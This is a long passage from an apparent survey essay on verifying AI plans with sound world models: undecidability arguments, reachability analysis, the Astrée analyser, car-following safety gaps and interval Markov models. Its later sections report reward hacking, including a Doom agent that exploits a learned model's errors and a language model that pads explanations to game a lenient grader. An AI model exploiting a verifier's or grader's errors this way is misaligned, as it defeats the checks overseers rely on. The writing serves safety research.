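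Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They then describe a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs another program T on an input I and harms people if, and only if, T halts. A procedure that correctly judged the harmfulness of every program could therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general.

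A certifier avoids this limit because it only has to be right when it approves a program, and does not have to let the machine act "otherwise". Given HaltHarm, it could spend an hour searching for a proof that T runs forever, approve the program if it finds one, and answer "not approved" if it does not. This procedure always finishes and never approves a harmful program.

A sound certifier that always gives an answer cannot be complete, meaning it cannot approve every safe program. It must refuse infinitely many of them. If it refused only finitely many, someone could add those programs to a list of exceptions, and the result would be a perfect harm detector, which cannot exist.

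Refusing some programs matters in practice only if they include ones people want. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no general method can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator either, yet this has hardly held back the development of reliable calculators. Engineers can write the program in a way they can check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty could not accept such restrictions. This may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness that does not follow from their theorem. It also concerns the AI system's own program. A certifier can check the system's plan instead, and a charging schedule is a finite list of times with no loops, however complicated the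 program that produced it. If the system proposes a policy that is an arbitrary program, the same problem arises, and the certifier has to require a simpler form.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use the busy beaver problem to show how hard tiny programs can be to predict. The problem is to find the most marks a program of a given size can leave on a tape before it halts. When they wrote, the answer was unknown even for programs with five states. An online collaboration found the five-state answer in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. This case could be solved even though the general problem is undecidable.

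A more basic reason undecidability cannot support the parity claim is that it applies to checkers of any capability. Even a procedure a thousand times more capable than the AI system could not judge every program correctly. If the theorem ruled out certification, a better world model would not make it possible.

### Must the verifier be an AGI itself?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) tries to connect undecidability with capability. It argues that no verifier of AGI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once. It accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though in the worst case the computation is infeasible. It then argues that an AI system can evade a weaker verifier, which covers only part of the system's behaviour, and that a verifier strong enough to represent all of that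 behaviour must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program. According to Gumbau Mezquita, such a verifier is itself an AGI and needs its own verifier, and so on without end.

The argument about strong verifiers mistakenly equates Turing-completeness with general intelligence. An interpreter for a toy programming language may be only a page of code, yet with enough memory it is Turing-complete. It can run a very capable program if someone supplies one, but it has no knowledge or plans. The theorem about the endless regress also assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, which a proof checker does not need to do.

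The theorem behind the argument about weak verifiers assumes that the verifier observes the system's behaviour on only a finite set of inputs. It also assumes that the verifier is "faithful", meaning that it must approve whenever everything it observes looks right. Such a verifier must approve a program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The theorem is correct about testing, but a verifier can also read the program. If a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, a short proof shows that the result is always even, so nobody has to test every number.

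A cautious certifier is not faithful in this sense, because it rejects a system that has passed every test but comes without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses unfaithful verifiers, arguing that they approve nothing or reject safe systems. But the bounding reply already allows for rejecting some safe systems. Gumbau Mezquita later discusses proof-carrying code, which requires an AI system to attach a safety proof before it acts, and grants that the verifier stays fast but blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Defenders of certification propose roughly the same arrangement.

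The paper is more persuasive about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of rules that turn each version of a program into the next, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. So a certificate for one version does not automatically cover the next. Operators could halt the system after each change and check it again, but if it keeps running during the check, it acts without a certificate. The problem is less serious if the certifier checks every plan before it takes effect, because plans from the new version go through the same check. The system must then be unable to rewrite the certifier.

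### Predicting one's own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the undecidability results leave room for methods that work on some AI systems. Their own argument is meant to apply to any particular system that is intelligent enough:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to make such a prediction.
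3. So there can be no such algorithm.

The second premise relies on the algorithm being simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system can run any computation that is sufficiently simpler than itself, so it could run the algorithm and learn, without weighing the reasons, what it was going to decide. For the first premise, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum appeal to the intuition that nothing can replace the weighing of reasons, and they acknowledge that they have no argument from first principles.

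Even if the intuition is right, it is about exact results. Someone playing chess on a website that accepts only legal moves may not know which move they will choose in a difficult position, but they can be certain that the move they play will be legal. Similarly, an AI system may be unable to predict which charging schedule it will choose, yet know that no schedule can make the chargers draw more than 280 megawatts. If it ran the certifier on itself, it would learn only that limit. Learning the limit does not conflict with the first premise, so the argument does not apply to limits that hold whatever the system decides, though it does apply to attempts to prove safety by predicting that the system will decide against doing harm. A certifier that receives a finished plan does not need that prediction.

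Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not cover probabilistic predictions either, since people can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They use the good regulator theorem to fill this gap, but it is too weak. They also regard a checker that is more complex than the AI system but not intelligent as purely hypothetical, although large weather simulations already do heavy computation with no ability to plan. They reasonably demand that any probabilistic method come with a provable margin of error, and they see no reliable way to provide one for generally intelligent systems.

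### What a capable agent must contain

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a real connection between capability and world models. They consider an environment with finitely many states, where action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. An agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps. It achieves each goal with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

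|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method resembles offering the agent bets. For example, the agent will try action a in state s a hundred times, and it can aim for s′ to follow either at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent aims for whichever is more likely. As r increases from zero, the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the typical number of times s′ follows. If it switches at around 30, the probability P that s′ follows is about 0.3.

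The agent's policy therefore encodes a world model, which must be more accurate if the agent is more competent or can handle longer goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not encode a world model. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can observe the environment's whole state and does not choose actions at random. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result beyond those conditions.

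All this concerns the AI system, not the certifier, which does not have to achieve goals in the world. The theorem shows that every capable agent contains an accurate model, but this does not imply that every useful certifier must contain one. The theorem does strengthen the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that a dangerously capable AI system would show that good world models are possible. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting such models from agents and using them to improve safety.

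Conversely, Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined goal. This gives the parity claim some support, because a certifier with a fully accurate model would contain most of the knowledge of a general agent. However, the bounding reply does not require full accuracy.

The error formula also shows why an agent's model may be unsuitable for certification. With goals of up to 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with probability one half. For a transition with probability 1 in 1,000, it can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. An agent could therefore run a grid competently while encoding almost nothing about a fault that occurs once in a thousand hours. An engineer with good maintenance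 records might know that failure rate better than the agent.

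## How can a model bound harm without predicting what will happen?

Dalrymple uses music to illustrate how a model can bound harm without predicting what will happen. A person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that it will not damage their hearing if it stays below 80 decibels. They do not need to know which piece comes next, or whether a human or a machine composed it.

The limit works because any piece of music, including one nobody has written yet, can damage hearing only through the sound pressure that reaches the ear. A meter and a cut-off switch can control that pressure.

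The 80-decibel limit protects only against hearing damage from loud sound. A quiet song can still keep a baby awake, spread a lie or carry a coded instruction to unlock a door, and an AI system that set out to deafen someone could use a drug instead. The meter also has to measure the sound at the ear, because headphones can be harmful in a room that is almost silent. Damage depends on how long a person listens as well, so the limit assumes a certain number of listening hours per week.

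Dalrymple conjectures more broadly that people can find similar limits that protect against catastrophe. Under this "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", a world model's possible histories have a set of features that people can understand, each with a value of zero or less. The hypothesis also includes two further claims: that humanity very probably survives if all of these features stay near zero, and that technology within reach of current science can keep them there. For hearing, the feature could be zero up to 80 decibels and drop by one for each decibel above that, so 95 decibels would score −15.

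Dalrymple hopes to define such features through boundaries that an AI system must not cross, such as one around the human body. Such a rule might cover violence and pandemics, but Dalrymple concedes that it would probably also stop the system from preventing deaths from cancer, because a tumour lies inside the boundary. The hypothesis is much less certain than the rule about music, where the physiology is well understood.

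### Sound abstraction and reachability

A single limit works for a quantity that a meter can measure. If the harm would come hours after the action, the certifier needs a coarse model that projects its limits forward in time and keeps them valid at every step. To do this, the model must pass the step-by-step comparison that Dalrymple and colleagues require.

Let X be the set of real states, and let f : X → ΔX give the probability distribution of the next real state. The coarse model has its own set of states A and its own dynamics g : A → ΔA. A relation a : X → P(A) links each real state to the coarse states that describe it. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

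f ; a ⪯ a ; g.

The semicolon means "and then", and the sign ⪯ means that the right side allows for everything that the left side can produce.

Without probabilities, the condition is about sets. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, use this version for computer programs. Write γ(E) for the set of real states that a coarse description E covers, F for the real step and F♯ for the coarse one. Then soundness requires

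F(γ(E)) ⊆ γ(F♯(E)).

If every real state that the description covers advances by one step, the new description must cover all the resulting states.

Engineers use such models for reachability analysis, which has three parts:

1. Write down a set that contains every state the system could start in.
2. Compute a set that contains every state it could reach in one more step, and repeat until a step adds nothing new.
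3. Compare the result with the set of forbidden states. If the two do not overlap, the system can never enter a forbidden state.

Take an electrical transformer whose temperature next hour is half its present temperature plus a heating term. The heating term depends on the load and the weather, but the wiring and the local climate keep it between 20 and 35 degrees. The transformer starts between 40 and 50 degrees, and the specification forbids temperatures of 90 degrees or more. Suppose the model can store temperature ranges only as whole blocks, so it widens each range to include all of any block the range partly covers.

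| | Range with 10-degree blocks | Range with 50-degree blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 to 50 | 0 to 50 |
| After 1 hour | 40 to 60 | 0 to 100 |
| After 2 hours | 40 to 70 | 0 to 100 |
| After 3 hours | 40 to 70 | 0 to 100 |

With 10-degree blocks, the third hour adds no new temperatures, so no later hour can either, and the temperature never passes 70. This result requires no forecast of the load and holds for every schedule the AI system could propose. The model with 50-degree blocks is just as sound, but its range includes 90, so the verifier does not certify a safe transformer.

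A stricter specification requires more knowledge. If the specification forbade 65 degrees, a limit of 70 would no longer be enough, and the verifier would also have to check the schedule. If the schedule keeps the heating term to 30 or less, the temperature stays at or below 60, which would meet the specification.

### The distance between two cars

A driver's behaviour is harder to forecast than a transformer's load. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a method that doesn't need the forecast. They worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and wanted firmer evidence of safety than test drives. Showing statistically that a car has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident per hour would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change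 to the planning software.

Their rule for a single lane assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. During its reaction time the rear car is still accelerating as hard as it can, and after that it brakes only as hard as it is sure to manage. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a its greatest acceleration and b its least braking, and B is the front car's greatest braking.

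Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is one second, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 31.5 metres while reacting and another 136.1 while braking. The front car takes 56.3 metres to stop. The gap therefore has to be about 111 metres.

The proof needs to cover only two moments. If the cars ever travel at the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and a starting gap larger than d keeps the cars apart at both moments.

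Induction extends this to a whole journey. The rear car may drive as it likes while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within one reaction time, at a rate of at least b, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and the formula rules one out during the response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal verification of these rules, uses the same invariant, that the cars always keep enough distance to stop before colliding.

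This calculation does not depend on the front driver's state of mind. Even if that driver is drunk, asleep or trying to cause a crash, the rear car will not hit them, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than 8 metres per second squared.

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. A two-second gap at this speed is 60 metres. Ignoring the length of the cars, a lane with 60-metre gaps carries 1,800 cars an hour, and one with 111-metre gaps carries about 970. If there is no limit on the front car's braking, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 168 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, and that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the parameters, since a higher B makes the assumption about other cars true more often but also makes the driving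 more defensive.

Better knowledge of the rear car can also shorten the gap, so tightening a bound does not always require better predictions of the outside world. If the car's engineers can guarantee braking of 6 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the formula gives about 42 metres. That is less than the two-second gap, although the model contains no more information about the driver ahead.

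The rule also deals with other cars one at a time. The car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest, so heavier traffic only adds more calculations of the same kind. The rule doesn't require cars to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the limits could then contradict each other, and the model would have to consider all the vehicles together.

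Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to weaken the specification because a car surrounded by others cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid being surrounded only by staying in the car park. They therefore aim to prove that the car never causes an accident, using a definition of blame based on the duty of care in tort law. Such a proof would not rule out crashes that others cause, and a passenger may care more about being in a crash than about whose fault it was.

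### How looseness adds up

The limits so far are certain if their assumptions hold. Many specifications instead limit a probability, and that limit can become looser over many steps. Suppose the model shows only that the chance of harm at each step is between 0.01 and 0.05. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one harmful event is between 1 − 0.99¹⁰ and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.10 and 0.40. Over a hundred steps, it is between 0.63 and 0.99, and an upper limit of 0.99 is useless for almost any purpose. The transformer's limit did not loosen because each hour led back to the same range.

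These calculations usually use an interval Markov decision process, which is a robust Markov decision process in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. For example, a machine might be normal, strained or broken. In any hour, a normal machine has a 0.01 to 0.05 probability of breaking and a 0.05 to 0.20 probability of becoming strained, while a strained machine has a 0.10 to 0.30 probability of breaking.

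The verifier works backwards from the end. With one hour left, the worst probability of a breakdown is 0.05 for a normal machine and 0.30 for a strained one. With two hours left, the worst case for a normal machine is

0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.15.

The three terms cover breaking immediately, breaking after becoming strained, and breaking after staying normal. The most favourable probabilities give about 0.02. If the specification tolerates at most 0.10, the verifier rejects, even though the true figure may be well below that limit.

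Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to policies in the form of neural networks. Their networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. Bacci and Parker group similar states together and compute the lowest and highest probability with which the network picks each action anywhere in the group. They prove that for any state s in a group ŝ,

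Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ Prᵐᵃˣ(failure within k steps from ŝ),

where the right side is the worst case in the interval model. Simple groupings gave limits that were too high to be useful, so the method repeatedly splits groups to reduce the uncertainty.

Engineers can also build interval models without knowing a system's exact equations. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a method for unknown nonlinear systems. The method uses sampled data and an upper limit on how sharply the next state can change as the current one changes, and its guarantee is probabilistic. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that interval models generally take more computation than ordinary ones, because each transition needs two numbers, but have advantages for specifications with no time limit.

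### Where the looseness comes from

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows that much of the looseness in a limit can come from how the model represents what its builders know. A loose limit therefore does not necessarily mean that the model contains too little knowledge.

The method divides the possible states into regions, and the disturbances, such as random friction, into pieces of known probability. For each combination of region, action and piece, it computes a set containing every state the system could reach next. The probability of landing in a target region is at most the total probability of the pieces whose set overlaps that region, and at least the total for the pieces whose set lies wholly inside it.

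This discards information. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, each of five equally likely pieces has a set that straddles two neighbouring regions. Every lower limit is zero because no set lies wholly inside one region. The interval model therefore allows the system to miss both of the last two regions every time, although the fifth piece always sends it to one of them. Their set-valued model keeps the fixed probability of one fifth for that pair and takes the worst case only over which of the two regions the system enters.

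The comparison between the models used a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target while avoiding forbidden areas. The figures are averages over 100 starting regions.

| Model | Pieces of disturbance | Guaranteed chance of success | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 37 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Interval | 101 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Set-valued | 37 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Set-valued | 101 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

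Every row uses the same vehicle and disturbances, so the guarantee rose from 0.05 in the first row to 0.71 in the last without any new information about the world. The improvement required more computation, about 28 minutes on a single processor thread for the last row compared with 7 or 8 for the first. This is good evidence that a certifier can sometimes become much more useful without becoming better informed.

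This evidence also comes from a very small world. Another of Gracia and Lahijanian's tests models heating and divides each room's temperature into 12 bands. Two rooms produce 144 regions and four produce 20,736. At the same resolution, ten rooms would produce about 62 billion, and a national grid has far more than ten variables.

A commenter on Dalrymple's plan doubted for this reason that model checking could work for a large world model, even in principle. The verifier would either run out of time before checking every case or depend on the quality of its coarse description. Dalrymple agreed that tighter limits take more computing time, but answered that a limit can be sound after a finite amount of computing, however detailed the underlying model. If the limit is too loose to justify confidence in a policy, nobody releases the policy. The project then produces nothing useful, but it doesn't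 cause a catastrophe, and the operators still have their backup controller.

This is a good answer as long as someone has proved that the coarse description is sound. Dalrymple expects AI to learn most such descriptions, and a learned description that merely looks right could understate the danger. Dalrymple also did not expect existing methods to scale well, and thought that AI would have to search for proofs that combine several kinds of argument. On this view, the hardest part is a framework in which people can combine small world models into large ones.

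### Simple rules and long searches

Skalse uses chess to show how a modest world model could help check a strong policy, because the rules of chess are much simpler than good play. Suppose developers want to be sure nobody can beat their chess program within n moves. They could pay people to play against it and retrain it whenever it loses, but these players may overlook a winning strategy. The developers could instead train a second network to predict only what each move does to the board, and then prove the claim relative to that model.

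Skalse uses chess to illustrate worlds whose rules people would have to learn, although they could write the rules of chess by hand. Ordinary statistics can put an upper limit on the share of positions in which the learned rules are wrong, but the program might steer towards those positions. Skalse suggests comparing the model's predictions with the real board during play, and shutting the program down or switching it to a safe mode at the first disagreement.

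The proof still has to cover every line of play. If the program always makes the same move in a given position, only the opponent's choices create new lines, but the opponent may have around 30 moves to choose from each turn. Five moves by the opponent give about 24 million lines, and ten give about 590 trillion. A verifier can save work by merging lines that reach the same position, but the search soon becomes enormous and may take more computing power than the chess program uses.

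A verifier can avoid the search by proving a cruder claim. If the opponent has only a king left, they will never checkmate the program. A lone king cannot give check or become another piece, so the proof takes two lines. Like the limit on the transformer, it works because the fact it relies on stays true after every move. Most positions have no such fact, and the verifier then has to search or refuse.

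### Tight bounds on flight software

Aircraft software provides some of the best evidence that sound limits can be tight for a large program. Researchers at the École normale supérieure began developing an analyser called Astrée in November 2001. It examines a C program without running it and computes limits on the program's variables that hold in every possible run. It then checks whether any operation could cause a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. Astrée needs little information about the outside world, mainly the ranges of some hardware inputs and a maximum running time, and it contains no model of the weather or the pilot.

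According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analyser proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 was free of all such errors. It analysed the program's 132,000 lines in an hour and twenty minutes on a PC, with no false alarms. Airbus used an extended version on the A380's software before the aircraft's first flight in 2005. *AstréeA*, a paper on the tool's successor, cites the Airbus results as disproof of the belief, held by some, that sound analysers would always raise too many false alarms to be useful for verification.

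Blanchet and colleagues put considerable effort into reducing false alarms. The existing analyser they started with raised 1,200 on the main program. They worked with software that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that they could presume every alarm was false. They traced alarms back through the code by hand, found where the analysis had lost precision and changed the analyser. By their 2003 paper, they had reduced the alarms to 11, or 3 on some versions of the program.

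Digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining new readings with earlier results, show why this took specialists. In an example from the École normale supérieure, each new value includes 1.5 times the last value minus 0.7 times the one before. If the analyser records only that both earlier values lie between −M and M, it must allow for a next value as large as 2.2M, before adding the new reading. This limit more than doubles at each step and soon exceeds any number the computer can store. But the filter is stable, because the two earlier values are related and their effects largely cancel. Blanchet and colleagues designed a new kind of description, an ellipse that contains the possible pairs of successive values. Using such ellipses, Astrée finds that the value in the example always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

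Some of this work counts against the bounding reply. Blanchet and colleagues report that the analysis raised false alarms if it ignored any part of the program, although other tools had succeeded by looking at only a small part of a program. The limits for the main loop alone filled a 4.5-megabyte file, with around 82,000 statements about a program that had 75,000 lines after simplification. The certifier needed a great deal of detail about the program, though no knowledge of how to fly an aircraft. The LessWrong critic would expect this need for detail when everything in a system affects everything else.

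Later users had to do work of their own. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how Airbus engineers analysed another control program of about 200,000 lines, at six hours per run. The first run raised 467 alarms. Many came from one small routine that the program used repeatedly, where Astrée was jumping to wider ranges for variables too often. It does this when a variable's range keeps growing in a loop, so that the analysis finishes in a reasonable time. The engineers could not correct this themselves, so Astrée's developers added a new option, which reduced the alarms to 327. The engineers then set Astrée to treat each entry in certain tables separately, which left 11.

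At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real error, a division by the sum of two hardware readings that could both be zero. The engineers had to investigate every alarm because the analyser treats a program as stopping at an error, so one real error can hide others. They eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero. But Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, so the supplier must be ready to adapt the tool.

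Astrée's success also depends on the kind of software it analyses. The Airbus programs use a restricted form of C, and a tool generates most of the code from engineers' diagrams. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure. Even 1% would mean a thousand false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée eventually reached zero false alarms on Airbus control software of up to a million lines, but that it cannot analyse most C programs precisely and efficiently.

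The developers next tried the same approach on 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in which several processes run at once and can interact in many different orders. According to *INS*, a summary from ANR, the French research agency that funded the work, after four years the new analyser could process the whole program but still raised many alarms.

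## What happens when a policy is chosen to exploit the model's errors?

A sound limit protects people only while the model's assumptions are true. If a few cars can brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, the proof about following distances is still valid, but the 111-metre gap will sometimes be too short. Any large world model will probably contain some errors like this about things it does represent. Most of these errors would matter little if plans were chosen roughly at random, but an AI system searches for the best plan it can find, and that search can select plans that exploit them.

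A policy can exploit the model's errors without any bad intent. Suppose the grid model slightly understates how hot a transformer gets when it runs near its limit all evening. Schedules that overwork the transformer then look safer and cheaper in the model than they are. A program that ranks schedules by their cost in the model will tend to rank these near the top, even though it contains no information about the error.

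### An error rate for which policy?

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for model error with the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far, then it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.905. As long as the model has been right at every step, the proof applies to what really happened.

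Engineers could try to establish ε by comparing the model with past records and counting how often it was wrong, which gives an average over the policies that produced those records. Or they could try to prove a limit on the error that holds in every state and for every action, which would cover any policy.

The average is much easier to get, but a search can make it useless. Suppose the model wrongly approves 10 harmful plans out of a possible 10,000, so its error rate on randomly chosen plans is 0.1%. Now suppose that these misjudged plans look unusually good in the model, so the AI system proposes one whenever it finds one. Although the model's error rate stays the same, the chance that the system proposes a misjudged plan is about 10% if it looks through 100 randomly chosen plans, about 65% if it looks through 1,000, and 100% if it looks through them all.

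So ε has to hold for the policy the search produces. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, sets a stricter standard for a verifier that decides at run time whether a robot may act. A search must not be able to reach any region of inputs where the verifier's score is wrong. According to the survey, no shared benchmark yet measures how exploitable different verifiers are.

### Robots that succeed only in the model

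Researchers have repeatedly seen this effect in robots trained inside learned world models. These cases show how a search exploits a model's errors, although nobody built the models as certifiers or claims they are sound.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a robot arm's cameras will show as it handles objects. One model learned from human demonstrations, which mostly showed the task going well, and it typically erred by showing the robot succeeding when it would have failed. When the researchers trained a control policy entirely inside this model, the policy exploited these errors, training became unstable, and success on the real robot fell. Another model learned from up to 30 hours of unsupervised play, which included many missed grasps, slips and collisions. Training inside that model raised real-world success rates by up to 65%.

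Both models started from the same pretrained network. The better one had more data and far more examples of failure, so a model's coverage of failures seems to matter separately from its general ability.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *WoVR* how the error rate changes as the policy changes. They also trained robot policies inside a video model and tested them on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Success inside the model could keep rising while success on LIBERO lagged behind, because the improving policy made movements that were rare in the model's training data. The researchers then recorded the improved policy and retrained the model on the recordings, after which the two success rates agreed more closely.

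The source of the data mattered more than the amount. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the method reached an average success rate of 75.8% on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised the rate to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

This remedy is fine for a robot arm that might drop an object, but much less useful for a dangerous system, because the certifier has to judge the new policy before anyone runs it.

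In the best-known case, described in *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. A neural network learned to imitate the game from 10,000 rounds of random play, and the agent practised only inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some rounds, or that made fireballs disappear as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes this case.

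Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness it uses when generating the next moment. They then tested the agents in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

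The agents trained in the two least random models did no better in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which scored about 210, despite almost perfect scores inside the models. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent didn't need a loophole, because the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. More randomness made loopholes harder to use, and at 1.15 the agent scored higher in the real game than in the model. At higher temperatures, the model became too difficult to learn from.

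The agent's controller had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, while the network that predicted the game had about 1.7 million. Exploiting a learned model can therefore take far less capacity than building one, so a certifier would not be safe just because it was larger than the policy. The agent did have an advantage, because its inputs included the model's hidden internal state. Engineers could deny an AI system such access in some designs. That would be harder in Dalrymple's scheme, where the AI system needs to know what is in the model to supply a proof about it.

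### How accurate is accurate enough?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable error is almost unavoidable, in a particular sense. Let J(π) be the reward that policy π can expect in reality and Ĵ(π) the reward it can expect in the model. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks backwards:

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

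The theorem applies to finite worlds in which policies can vary continuously, for example by making an action slightly more likely. In such a world, a model ranks some pair of policies backwards unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does or ranks them all equal. So a simplified model that misses some differences between policies, but not all, must get others backwards. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the real reward and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it are ranked backwards. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings are identical, unless the model ranks all policies equal.

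A certifier can tolerate this because it does not have to rank policies. For example, a model might put a transformer's upper temperature limit at 70 degrees under schedule A and 65 under schedule B, when the real peaks are 50 and 60. The model ranks the schedules in the wrong order, but both limits are true.

The paper also works out how far ahead one can plan before a wrong ranking becomes costly. Let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and κ is the size of ranking mistake one will tolerate. The model makes no mistake larger than κ if the effective planning horizon is at most

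H = ½ [ (1 + κ) + √( (1 − κ)² + 4κ/δ ) ].

If κ is 1, a δ of 0.001 gives a horizon of about 33 steps, and a δ of 0.0001 gives 101. A model ten times as accurate therefore allows planning only about three times as far. δ is the worst case over everything the policy might do, so a low average error on test data does not establish its value.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual rewards stayed close for a policy that swings up a two-jointed pendulum, and attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. The detailed comparison covers just one task, however. Operators could similarly certify a grid schedule one evening at a time, but this would not help with harms that take years to appear.

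Another option is to find the errors and repair them. In *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a judge compares two sequences of events generated by the model and picks the more realistic one. The method chooses sequences from regions where several versions of the model disagree. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. In a 20-by-20 maze, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

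These are large improvements, but an agent trying to get through a wall needs only one of the remaining errors. The judge was also a program that knew the true rules of the maze. Human judges would do well at spotting a robot that passes through a wall, but much worse at spotting a chemical reaction that runs slightly too fast.

### Errors that only cost caution

How much damage a search can do depends on the direction of the errors. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this in a setting where they could compute the true score of every answer. A language model had to explain an access-control system's decision to allow or block a request by citing the features that determined it. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features matter in each. The researchers trained the language model on the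 scores of various flawed graders, while an exact grader recorded the true scores.

One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so the language model learned to add them to its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. By the end of training, the flawed grader's average score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.871.

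At the same rate of ranking mistakes, graders that were too generous did more damage than graders that were too strict. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, but the amount of damage varied too much to predict.

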